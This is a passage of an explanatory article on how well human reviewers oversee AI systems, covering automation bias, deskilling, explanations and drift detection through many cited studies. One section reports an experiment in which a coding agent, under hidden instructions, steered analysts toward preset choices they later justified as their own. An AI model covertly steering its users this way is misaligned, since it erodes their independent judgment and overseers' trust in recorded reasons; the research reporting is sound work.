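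Knowing about AI's weaknesses may not be enough to prevent this. Sánchez also describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Some received a language model's ordinary suggestions, and others received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases. The second group reasoned less accurately, so the errors did damage despite the training. The trial can't show whether the course reduced that damage, because every physician had taken it.

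### Does the label "AI" matter?

People also follow bad advice from other people. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy about equally. If this were always true, "automation bias" would be a slightly misleading name, because people would be taking advice too readily whatever its source.

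Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, found that it can matter whether reviewers are told a suggestion came from a person or an algorithm. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, telling some that the grade came from a colleague and others that it came from an algorithm. A list marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect, so the teachers could easily work out the fair grade. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which made the fair grade 8 and the suggested 5 too harsh, while the others saw one correct answer, which made the fair grade 2 and the 5 too lenient. The study randomized both the label and the direction of the error.

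The teachers then gave their own grade. Goulas and colleagues measured the "grading fairness gap", which is the distance between that grade and the fair one:

gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|

A teacher who left the harsh 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3, and one who raised it to 7 would have a gap of 1.

When the grade was too harsh, the average gap was 1.39 points under the human label and 1.59 under the AI label, a difference of about 14%. Adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics raised the difference to 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. When the grade was too lenient, the average gap was 1.94 points under the human label and 1.82 under the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

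Teachers left larger errors in grades that were too lenient than in grades that were too harsh, whether or not the grades were labeled as AI-generated, so the source of the grade was only part of the problem. Even without the AI label, many teachers left much of an obvious mistake uncorrected. The label made the remaining errors larger only for students whose grades were too low.

The explanation for the difference is less certain. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of it to teachers seeing the harsh algorithm as competent. However, they asked about competence after the teachers had graded, and on average the teachers rated even the harsh algorithm as less able than a colleague. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but they don't support the idea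 that the most technically confident employee is the safest reviewer.

The teachers had a checklist and didn't need to find the errors themselves, so this experiment is especially informative about deference to the AI. Real grading is more ambiguous, and it is unclear whether that would make teachers rely more on the AI or on their own judgment.

### Deferring without noticing

Reviewers may not know how much an AI has influenced them. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents explained why they changed a reading after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the rating itself, their reasons were mixed, and sometimes the AI had pointed to something they had overlooked. When only their confidence changed, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. A resident can become more confident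 this way without learning anything new about the image.

Those are the residents' own accounts, which may leave out a lot. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin compared what 50 professional analysts did with how they explained it. The analysts spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), they had to estimate the effect of a farm advice programme and recommend whether a fictional agricultural cooperative should expand or end it.

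The analysis involved four choices, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and hidden instructions told it to make an honest case for that option. The analysts, who didn't know this, chose the agent's favoured option 86% of the time, compared with about half the time if they had ignored the agent.

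The coin flips also mattered for the final advice. Someone who knew only which way the agent leaned on those choices could have predicted 82% of the analysts' recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the 86% figure.

Afterwards, the analysts correctly recalled most of what they had decided, and over half felt the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) contrasts this with the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions.

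Both options were defensible, so the analysts did not miss any errors by agreeing, and deferring on a close call can be sensible. KIberblick also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. But the gap between 86% and 15% is a problem for any agency that asks caseworkers to write down their reasons as proof of independent thought, because a caseworker could give good reasons and sincerely believe them even if they all came from the system. If caseworkers recorded a judgment before seeing the AI's answer, a form of cognitive forcing, the agency would at least have something to compare with the final decision.

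### Watching a system that is nearly always right

The planted errors in these experiments were frequent. Reviewers in an ordinary office may have a different problem because errors there are rare. If an AI is right 99% of the time and its errors are spread at random, there is a 37% chance that 100 files read by a caseworker contain no errors.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem among supervisors of industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate a process because the machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to check the machine's work. Bainbridge cited research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, which found that even motivated people struggle to watch a source for more than about half an hour when little happens.

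In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed later experiments and found that people monitor automation poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. Both experts and beginners do this, and simple practice doesn't prevent it. This suggests that a caseworker whose only job is checking scores might do better than one who checks them between phone calls, though boredom could cancel the advantage.

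Reviewers may also reasonably decide that a check isn't worth the effort. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online experiment in which people checked facts with the help of AI predictions. Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident. If the AI is usually right when it is confident, this saves a lot of time and adds little risk per case. But the AI's high-confidence errors then get the least scrutiny, and those may be the errors for which a deployer most needs a reviewer.

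### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who seldom does the task unaided may get worse at it. Another of Bainbridge's ironies is that automation takes away the practice people need to step in when it fails.

The most direct medical evidence comes from Poland, where Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four centres that introduced AI to spot polyps during colonoscopies (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). After that, the AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer.

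The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had worked for an average of nearly 28 years.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the decline. The later patients were slightly younger and included more men, but the decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas (the more worrying kind) found per examination hardly changed. The centres also got busier, with 795 colonoscopies in the analysis from before the AI arrived and 1,382 from afterwards, including those done with AI. Rushed doctors may find fewer adenomas even if they haven't lost any skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science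 Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, which after adjustment was no different from their starting rate.

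The two studies may be compatible, because the Polish doctors still used AI on other days when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline could be temporary, and mention an earlier finding that doctors' eyes travel a shorter distance when the AI is on. Doctors used to waiting for the AI to show a box on the screen might also search less on days without it. That would be a change of habit, which may be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. However, Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not fall after a system was introduced, although the doctors' growing experience could have hidden a decline.

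The Norwegian trial can't rule out a modest loss either, since some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase. Deskilling in colonoscopy is a plausible risk, supported so far by one worrying result. Neither study tested whether doctors became worse at finding the polyps that the AI misses, the skill that oversight depends on.

### Time, blame and authority

Some reviewers could catch the errors but work in conditions that prevent it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program compared diagnoses with the tests and procedures that Cigna considered acceptable for them, and doctors signed off on the rejections in batches. Cigna disputed the report. The program was not a learned model, but a more sophisticated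 system would not have made the review any better, since nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds.

Less extreme workloads also limit the catch rate. Suppose a caseworker has 60 files and eight hours, and checking a file properly takes 20 minutes. The caseworker can check 24 files and has to approve the other 36 unchecked. Even if they spot every error in the files they check, their catch rate will be about 40% unless they can guess which files are likely to contain errors. Halving the number of files would double the catch rate, while training in how to recognise errors would not raise it much.

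Incentives affect which errors reviewers will act on. A caseworker who approves a wrong score can share the blame with the provider and the system's buyer, but one who overrides a correct score has to explain the mistake alone, perhaps to a supervisor who asked for fewer overrides. If the AI is 95% accurate and both mistakes are equally harmful, the public is best served when caseworkers override on evidence that favours an error by at least 19 to 1. A caseworker who expects three times as much blame for a wrong override as for a wrong approval will want 57 to 1. This caution may look like automation bias in the records, even if the caseworker has an accurate view of the AI.

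In the experiment with Greek teachers, those who saw the algorithm as responsible for its grade tended to leave more of the harsh error in place. This fits the idea that people correct less when they feel that someone or something else will answer for the result. But Goulas and colleagues measured these views after the grading, so the teachers could also have been justifying what they had just done.

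A reviewer without the authority to change a result has a catch rate of zero, whatever they notice. Partial authority is more common and harder to spot. For example, if an agency requires a manager's signature to override a score, the catch rate depends partly on how often the manager is available and willing to sign. After a few refusals, a caseworker may well stop looking for errors, and the problem then looks like inattention.

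### Rejecting correct advice

Reviewers also reject AI output that is correct. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of both automation bias and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject information because it comes from an algorithm. In the pooling experiments by Berger and colleagues, people mostly kept their own answer even when the AI correctly disagreed.

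Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists AI predictions, extra information about the patient's context, or both. The context improved their performance, but on average the AI predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent, so they could count the same shadow on an X-ray twice.

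People can give an AI too little weight by underestimating the AI or by overestimating themselves. Suppose a fact-checker thinks a claim is 60% likely to be true based on their own evidence, and an AI with separate evidence puts the chance that it is false at 75%. If nothing else favours either answer, the odds that the claim is true are 1.5 (60/40) divided by 3 (75/25), or 0.5, which is a probability of 33%. The fact-checker should change their mind. But if they treat their own evidence as 80% reliable, the odds become 4 divided by 3, and they'll stick with "true" at 57%. They would also stick with it, at about 55%, if they judged their own evidence correctly but treated the AI as only 55% reliable.

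Reviewers may override an AI because they trust their own information too much or because they give the AI's too little weight, and the two causes call for different remedies. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy about the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, one of the researchers said that overconfidence in one's own information explained most of the departure from correct reasoning, more than the second cause, which they call "AI neglect". Telling these fact-checkers how accurate the AI is would therefore address the smaller problem. They would probably gain more from seeing how often they had been wrong themselves.

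The same person can miss an AI's errors and also reject its good advice. The fact-checkers relied too little on the AI overall, yet put in less effort when its confidence was high. A radiologist might likewise dismiss a correct warning about a scan that seems easy and accept a wrong one about a scan that seems hard.

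## Do explanations help reviewers catch errors?

Reviewers might find it easier to tell good advice from bad if they could see how an AI arrived at its answer. Much policy relies on this hope. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, overseers should be able to interpret a system's output correctly, and Gaube and colleagues list explainability among the things effective oversight may require. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make the logic of medical AI transparent so that clinicians can review it.

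People also hope that a human decision-maker can explain a decision to the person it affects, where a model produces only a number. This needs separate evidence from error-catching, because a caseworker could miss a wrong fraud score and still give the claimant a convincing explanation of the decision.

### What a reviewer can learn from an explanation

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Suppose a tool wrongly reports pneumonia on a chest X-ray, and the heatmap highlights the ribs. To spot the error, a doctor has to infer that the tool is responding to something other than the lungs, perhaps signs of age in the bones. If the heatmap highlights the lungs, the doctor learns less, because a tool can use the right part of the image and still produce the wrong diagnosis.

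Feature weights divide a score among the facts that went into it. Suppose a fraud score is 20 for a claim with nothing unusual, 40 if the claimant missed an appointment, 30 if they changed address, and 70 if they did both. The missed appointment adds 20 points alone and 40 if the address also changed. SHAP, a common method, assigns it the average, which is 30. The address change gets 20 in the same way. Adding both weights to the starting score of 20 gives the final score of 70.

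These weights describe the model's calculation, but the caseworker still has to find out whether the missed appointment is a sign of fraud. If the claimant was in hospital that day, the caseworker might subtract the 30 points and get 40. But without the missed appointment, the model would have given a score of 30, because it gives the two facts more weight together than separately.

A confidence score is the system's estimate of the chance that its output is right. It is only useful if calibrated, meaning that outputs with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Even then, a reviewer can use it to decide which files deserve more attention, but not to learn what is wrong with them.

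A language model can also explain its answer in ordinary prose. Such explanations are the easiest to read but may be the hardest to check, because the reviewer has to compare each statement with the file and think about what the text leaves out. The stated reasons may also have little to do with how the model produced its answer.

### Heatmaps and a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a model with a known bias. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read cases of acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

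Each clinician was due to see two cases without AI, three with an ordinary model and three with a deliberately biased one. One biased model, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%, and it changed as follows:

| Model | Change without heatmaps | Change with heatmaps |
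|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model, a gain that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have helped somewhat, but even at the top of that range, more than a third of the loss would have remained.

Malcom and Smith report that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To use this warning, clinicians had to recognize that a bright patch on a bone reflected the patient's age, and then conclude that they should ignore the diagnosis. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. The models are from 2022 or earlier, but a more accurate model wouldn't make that inference easier.

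The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a similar result with an ordinary model. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also had a heatmap. The improvement from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

The review rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, and some of these asked how people felt about explanations. In one, 118 people without medical expertise compared three kinds of explanation on understanding, trust and satisfaction. Trust is an odd measure of success for oversight, because a reviewer who trusts a wrong output more is less likely to override it.

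### More agreement, whether the AI is right or wrong

If an AI is more accurate than the people using it, even a bad explanation will raise their accuracy if it persuades them to follow the AI, so the gain doesn't show that the explanation helped them catch errors. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed this problem in earlier research in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. In one study of deceptive reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI 75%. The same problem might partly explain why *AutoAnalysis*, the 2026 follow-up by Vaccaro and colleagues to their 2024 meta-analysis, found larger gains over people alone in studies with explanations.

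Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or phrases for the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

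On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw which words led to its answer scored 88%. People with the AI's help therefore did better than either people or the AI alone, but the explanations didn't raise their scores further.

This average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In signal detection terms, people became more reluctant to override the AI without becoming much better at recognising its errors. This is harmful for an agency that wants its reviewers to catch mistakes, though it would help one whose reviewers reject too much good advice.

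The book reviews were an exception: the highlights raised people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. People could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw these obvious failures and learned to rely on the AI less. Participants also found out after every answer whether they had been right, which caseworkers seldom do.

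Confidence scores were useful for locating the AI's errors. The AI misjudged 8 of the 50 reviews in each set, and 7 of those errors were among the 25 reviews where its confidence was lowest. In that half, the odds that the AI was right were about 2.6 to 1, compared with 24 to 1 in the other half. A reviewer could therefore improve on the AI's low-confidence judgments with much weaker evidence, but would find the one error in the other half far harder to catch.

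Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the case for the second most likely answer when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often on those questions, but their overall accuracy did not rise significantly. Reviewers who suspect that the AI is wrong still need to be able to work out the right answer.

### Reasons written by a language model

The arguments for the logic questions came from a test preparation book and one of the researchers, but a language model can now write similar ones for every file in an office. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, studied AI-written explanations in a real competition for social innovations run by MIT Solve. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 non-expert screeners evaluated 48 entries on health equity. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation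 to pass or fail each entry, and some saw the recommendation with its reasons.

*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that the AI's recommendations improved evaluators' decisions when given without reasons. Adding reasons made evaluators more likely to follow the AI but did not improve their decisions. They were especially likely to follow advice to reject an entry, and so turned down more ideas that an independent expert panel thought should advance. The panel could have been wrong about some of these ideas, since nobody yet knew which would succeed. But judged by the panel's decisions, the written reasons discouraged evaluators from overriding the AI when it was wrong. Lane and colleagues think people read the persuasive text instead of checking the entry themselves.

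GPT-4 is old, and a newer model might give more accurate reasons, but it might also give more persuasive ones. More recently, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) also found that a language model's explanations increased reliance on AI, even when the AI was wrong, without improving accuracy. A study of primary care doctors and lay people judging images of skin lesions, reported by Digital Health Insights (2026), also suggests that adding explanations can do more harm than good.

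### Explanations that people choose not to open

People in these experiments saw the explanation automatically, but a reviewer in an office may have to click to see it, and may prefer not to.

In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender and decided which of two unemployed borrowers should get a real, interest-free $10,000 loan. An AI had classified one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. About 80% of participants chose to see these risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they had the option, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*.

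Chan was testing for wilful ignorance. People who earn more by following the AI may not want to find out that it penalises women or people who aren't white, because then they would have to give up money or knowingly go along with discrimination. The gap between 80% and 45% doesn't prove this, since people might skip explanations simply because reading them takes effort.

The better evidence comes from varying how participants were paid. Those whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the predictions but more likely to avoid the explanations. In a version that drew attention to fairness audits, they skipped explanations about 10 percentage points more often than people with neutral pay. The difference almost vanished when Chan replaced the information on race and gender with arbitrary details, which is hard to explain by laziness.

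Participants who learned that the AI had penalised non-White or female borrowers were more likely to override it. So an explanation can change decisions, but the people with the strongest incentive to follow the AI may never read it. A caseworker with a target for the number of debts raised would have a similar incentive.

A second experiment found a less deliberate reason for neglecting explanations. Participants considered a loan that the AI had labelled high risk, possibly because the borrower had a two-year employment gap. They said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap had led to the label. Then they found out for free that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate, which is no reason to expect a default.

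This should have made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap had caused the label, participants now knew that the label was misleading. But the amount they were willing to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%, and it rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan guided them through the logic. This is a problem for oversight because one of a reviewer's main advantages is having information the AI lacks. A caseworker who knows that a claimant was in hospital can use that fact properly only if they also know how much the missed appointment raised the score.

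### Are the reviewer's reasons the real ones?

Suppose a caseworker stops a claimant's benefits and writes that the claimant failed to declare some income in March. The income may be real and relevant, but perhaps the caseworker had already decided to stop the benefits because of a high fraud score, and then searched the file for a reason to write down. If the claimant proves that she did declare the income, the caseworker may look for another reason. The claimant can't effectively challenge the decision because she doesn't know that it was based on the score.

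People may do this sincerely, like the analysts in Anthropic's experiment, most of whom repeated the coding agent's arguments without mentioning the agent. An agency could test for this by hiding the score from caseworkers in a random sample of files. If hiding the score changes many decisions, but caseworkers who see it never mention it in their written reasons, those reasons omit something that influenced the decisions.

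Companies can also give a misleading account of what their software did. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The Vienna court that heard the case said there were clear signs that the information it gave her was false, because it showed her to have very good credit, while the actual assessment treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

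In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people subject to such an automated decision to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must let them understand which of their data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't understand either well enough to contest the result.

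In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the outcome. For instance, a lender might say that an applicant would have passed with two fewer late payments. If a company believes that the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to protect trade secrets.

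The Court linked this right to the right to contest decisions based solely on automated processing. It did not settle what a caseworker who only consults a score must disclose. Adding a person to the loop could therefore give the claimant a weaker explanation, if she receives only that person's own account. To contest the decision, she would need to know the score, what the caseworker checked, and whether the decision would have been different without the score.

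### When an explanation makes checking cheap

A statement about two late payments is also quick to check for anyone with the payment records. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that whether explanations help depends on how much effort checking takes. In their view, people accept wrong answers largely because checking seems to take more effort than it is worth. Many earlier explanations took about as long to check as doing the original task, so they gave people little reason to check.

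Five studies tested whether explanations help people catch an AI's errors. The 731 online participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so these participants could check the suggestion by following the path.

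In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares and hard to solve unaided, it led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions. Written directions such as "left, up, right" described the same path but didn't help, because participants had to trace them through the maze step by step. When the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version.

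Money mattered too. In another of the studies, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. The reasoning behind this can be written as a simple rule. If a check reliably finds any error, it is worthwhile for the reviewer when:

cost of checking < chance that the AI is wrong × cost to the reviewer of accepting a wrong answer

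If an AI is wrong 20% of the time, a 50-cent bonus makes a check worth up to 10 cents of effort, while a one-cent bonus makes it worth up to 0.2 cents. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, even the 50-cent bonus justifies only half a cent of effort. Explanations therefore have to become easier to check as AI gets more accurate, unless the reviewer has more to lose from a mistake.

Mazes suit explanations unusually well because a wrong path always contains a visible mistake. A fraud score, by contrast, can be wrong even when every fact behind it is true. And if software can detect that a path crosses a wall and colour it blue, it could also withhold the answer without a reviewer.

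Even so, the condition fits most of the other results. An explanation helps a reviewer catch errors when it makes an answer easy enough to check that the effort is worthwhile, given how likely the answer is to be wrong and how much harm a mistake would do. The heatmaps required a chain of medical inference, and reviewers could test the language model's reasons only by going back to the competition entry. A fraud system could come closer to meeting the condition by linking each reason to the record behind it, so that a caseworker can see in a few seconds that the claimant missed the appointment because she was in hospital.

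## Can reviewers notice that a model has drifted?

Model drift usually shows up only across many files, so a link to the right record can help a reviewer catch an error in one file but is unlikely to reveal drift.

### What changes when a model drifts

Sometimes a model drifts because its inputs change. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) mentions a hip-fracture model that relied on which scanner and technician had produced the X-ray. Such a model could get worse if a hospital bought new scanners, even though the patients' hips were no different.

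The condition can also become more or less common. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of a model for reading chest X-rays that transferred poorly between hospitals with different rates and types of pneumonia. Suppose a model flags 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it. If 20% of patients have pneumonia, about 69% of the flagged patients have it. If the rate falls to 2%, only about 16% do. The model's overall accuracy is 90% in both cases, but after the fall most of its alerts are wrong and a doctor has to reject them.

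In other cases, the relation between the inputs and the outcome changes. Statins made some models of cardiovascular risk inaccurate, because patients with the same measurements as before were now less likely to have heart attacks.

A sudden malfunction, in which the software or its data supply breaks, is a different problem from drift. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe how the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, monitors 17 radiology algorithms that it built itself. One of them, which maps nerve fibres, stopped running because staff had begun labelling the scans differently and the system no longer sent them to it. The model was fine, so the team only had to update the routing rules, whereas a model that has drifted usually needs recalibration or retraining.

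People easily notice a malfunction that stops a model's output. Before the Mayo Clinic expanded its monitoring in 2024, radiologists often reported missing results themselves. But a drifted model keeps producing outputs that look normal, and so do some broken models. For example, a routine update to a hospital's record system can change a variable's definition, and the model then calculates risks from the wrong numbers.

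### How many cases it takes to detect a decline

Suppose an AI's accuracy falls from 95% to 90%. It now makes twice as many errors, but that is only one more in every 20 cases. To tell the decline from bad luck, somebody needs enough cases in which the right answer is known. The usual approximation for the number of cases is:

n = [z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the old accuracy and p₁ the new one. Setting z₁ to 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a one-sided test, which looks only for a decline. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the decline if it is real. With these numbers:

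n = [1.645 × 0.218 + 0.84 × 0.300]² / 0.05² ≈ 150

Among 150 cases, the AI would make seven or eight errors on average at its old accuracy and 15 at its new one.

A doctor who learns the true diagnosis for five of the AI's cases a month would need two and a half years to collect 150 outcomes. A hospital that pools the outcomes from 40 such doctors would need about three weeks. By then, each doctor would know three or four outcomes and would probably have seen no errors.

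Doctors who rely on their impressions instead of waiting will often be wrong. Suppose a doctor becomes suspicious after seeing two errors in 20 cases. If the AI is still 95% accurate, the doctor has a 26% chance of seeing at least two errors and becoming suspicious without cause. If accuracy has fallen to 90%, the doctor has a 39% chance of seeing fewer than two and suspecting nothing.

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* illustrates how small real drift can look to a doctor at the bedside. It tested a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and was trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. Per 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, the model missed one more case of sepsis and raised seven more false alarms than it had in the earlier period. A doctor could notice this only by comparing current patients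 with those from almost a decade earlier.

Reviewers can also report every failure they see without anyone recognising the pattern. At the Mayo Clinic, specialists used a model that outlines arteries in the head and neck. They filed reports when it failed to produce anything, but each case seemed unique. The team had to pool a year of data to find that many failures came from the very large images and thin slices of a new type of CT scanner. Until then, specialists had to outline the arteries from scratch after each failure, which raised the median turnaround from 19 minutes to 44.

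A collapse in accuracy is much easier to detect than a slight decline. If accuracy falls from 95% to 60%, seven cases with known answers are enough to detect the drop, because the model would make two or more errors 84% of the time, compared with 4% at the old accuracy. One might therefore expect reviewers to notice at least a collapse.

### Forty heart sounds

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 participants in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. The researchers describe all the participants as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. In the instructions, the researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

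In fact, the researchers had edited the AI's recommendations so that they got worse with every block of ten sounds. The AI was right 90% of the time in the first block, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, the researchers also showed a sound wave from a different recording than the one being played, as an extra clue that something was badly wrong.

Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they classified a sound. The other half classified it first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer, which is a form of cognitive forcing.

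The AI ended up wrong every time, and participants' final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only six participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, still only 37.5% said they had noticed a decline.

Participants still corrected many of the AI's errors. The AI was wrong about every sound in the last block, so their 58% accuracy there was also their catch rate. They were also more accurate than the AI in the two middle blocks. In the first block, however, they did worse than the AI's 90%, so their review introduced more errors than it corrected. From the second block on, final accuracy was lower than the unaided baseline, measured in the group that judged first. A hospital using this AI would therefore have done better to stop using it after the first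 ten sounds, but few of its reviewers would have recommended that.

Judging before seeing the AI's answer didn't help. In the last block, participants who judged first scored 52%, about chance, while those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. With 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, this is weak evidence that judging first does harm, and no evidence that it protects reviewers from a failing system.

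One possible reason, which Schlicker and colleagues offer tentatively, is that people doubted themselves instead of the AI. In the group that judged first, the accuracy of initial judgments held steady from block to block, but confidence in those judgments fell. Trust in the AI also fell across both groups, but only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. A doctor who keeps disagreeing with a system that is supposedly 96% accurate may well blame their own hearing.

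The participants also had less information than the calculation assumes, because they got no feedback on the right answers. They had to infer the AI's errors from their own judgment of the sounds, which was often wrong. A reviewer who seldom learns what happened to a patient is in a similar position.

Schlicker and colleagues name several limits. The task was a small part of a diagnosis, with no patient to examine and no vital signs. The AI got steadily worse in the same order for everybody, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results. The last block had both wrong recommendations and mismatched pictures, so their effects can't be separated. Real malfunctions may be subtler or come and go, and real doctors face time pressure and competing demands, which would probably make detection harder, though more clinical information could make it easier. The participants' experience made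 no difference to the results, but few were cardiologists.

### The hospital that switched off its sepsis alerts

People sometimes notice that a model has drifted. The University of Michigan's hospital used the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that scores patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff when a score is high. In April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital turned off the alerts. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, write that the pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that used to suggest a bacterial infection could now come from the coronavirus.

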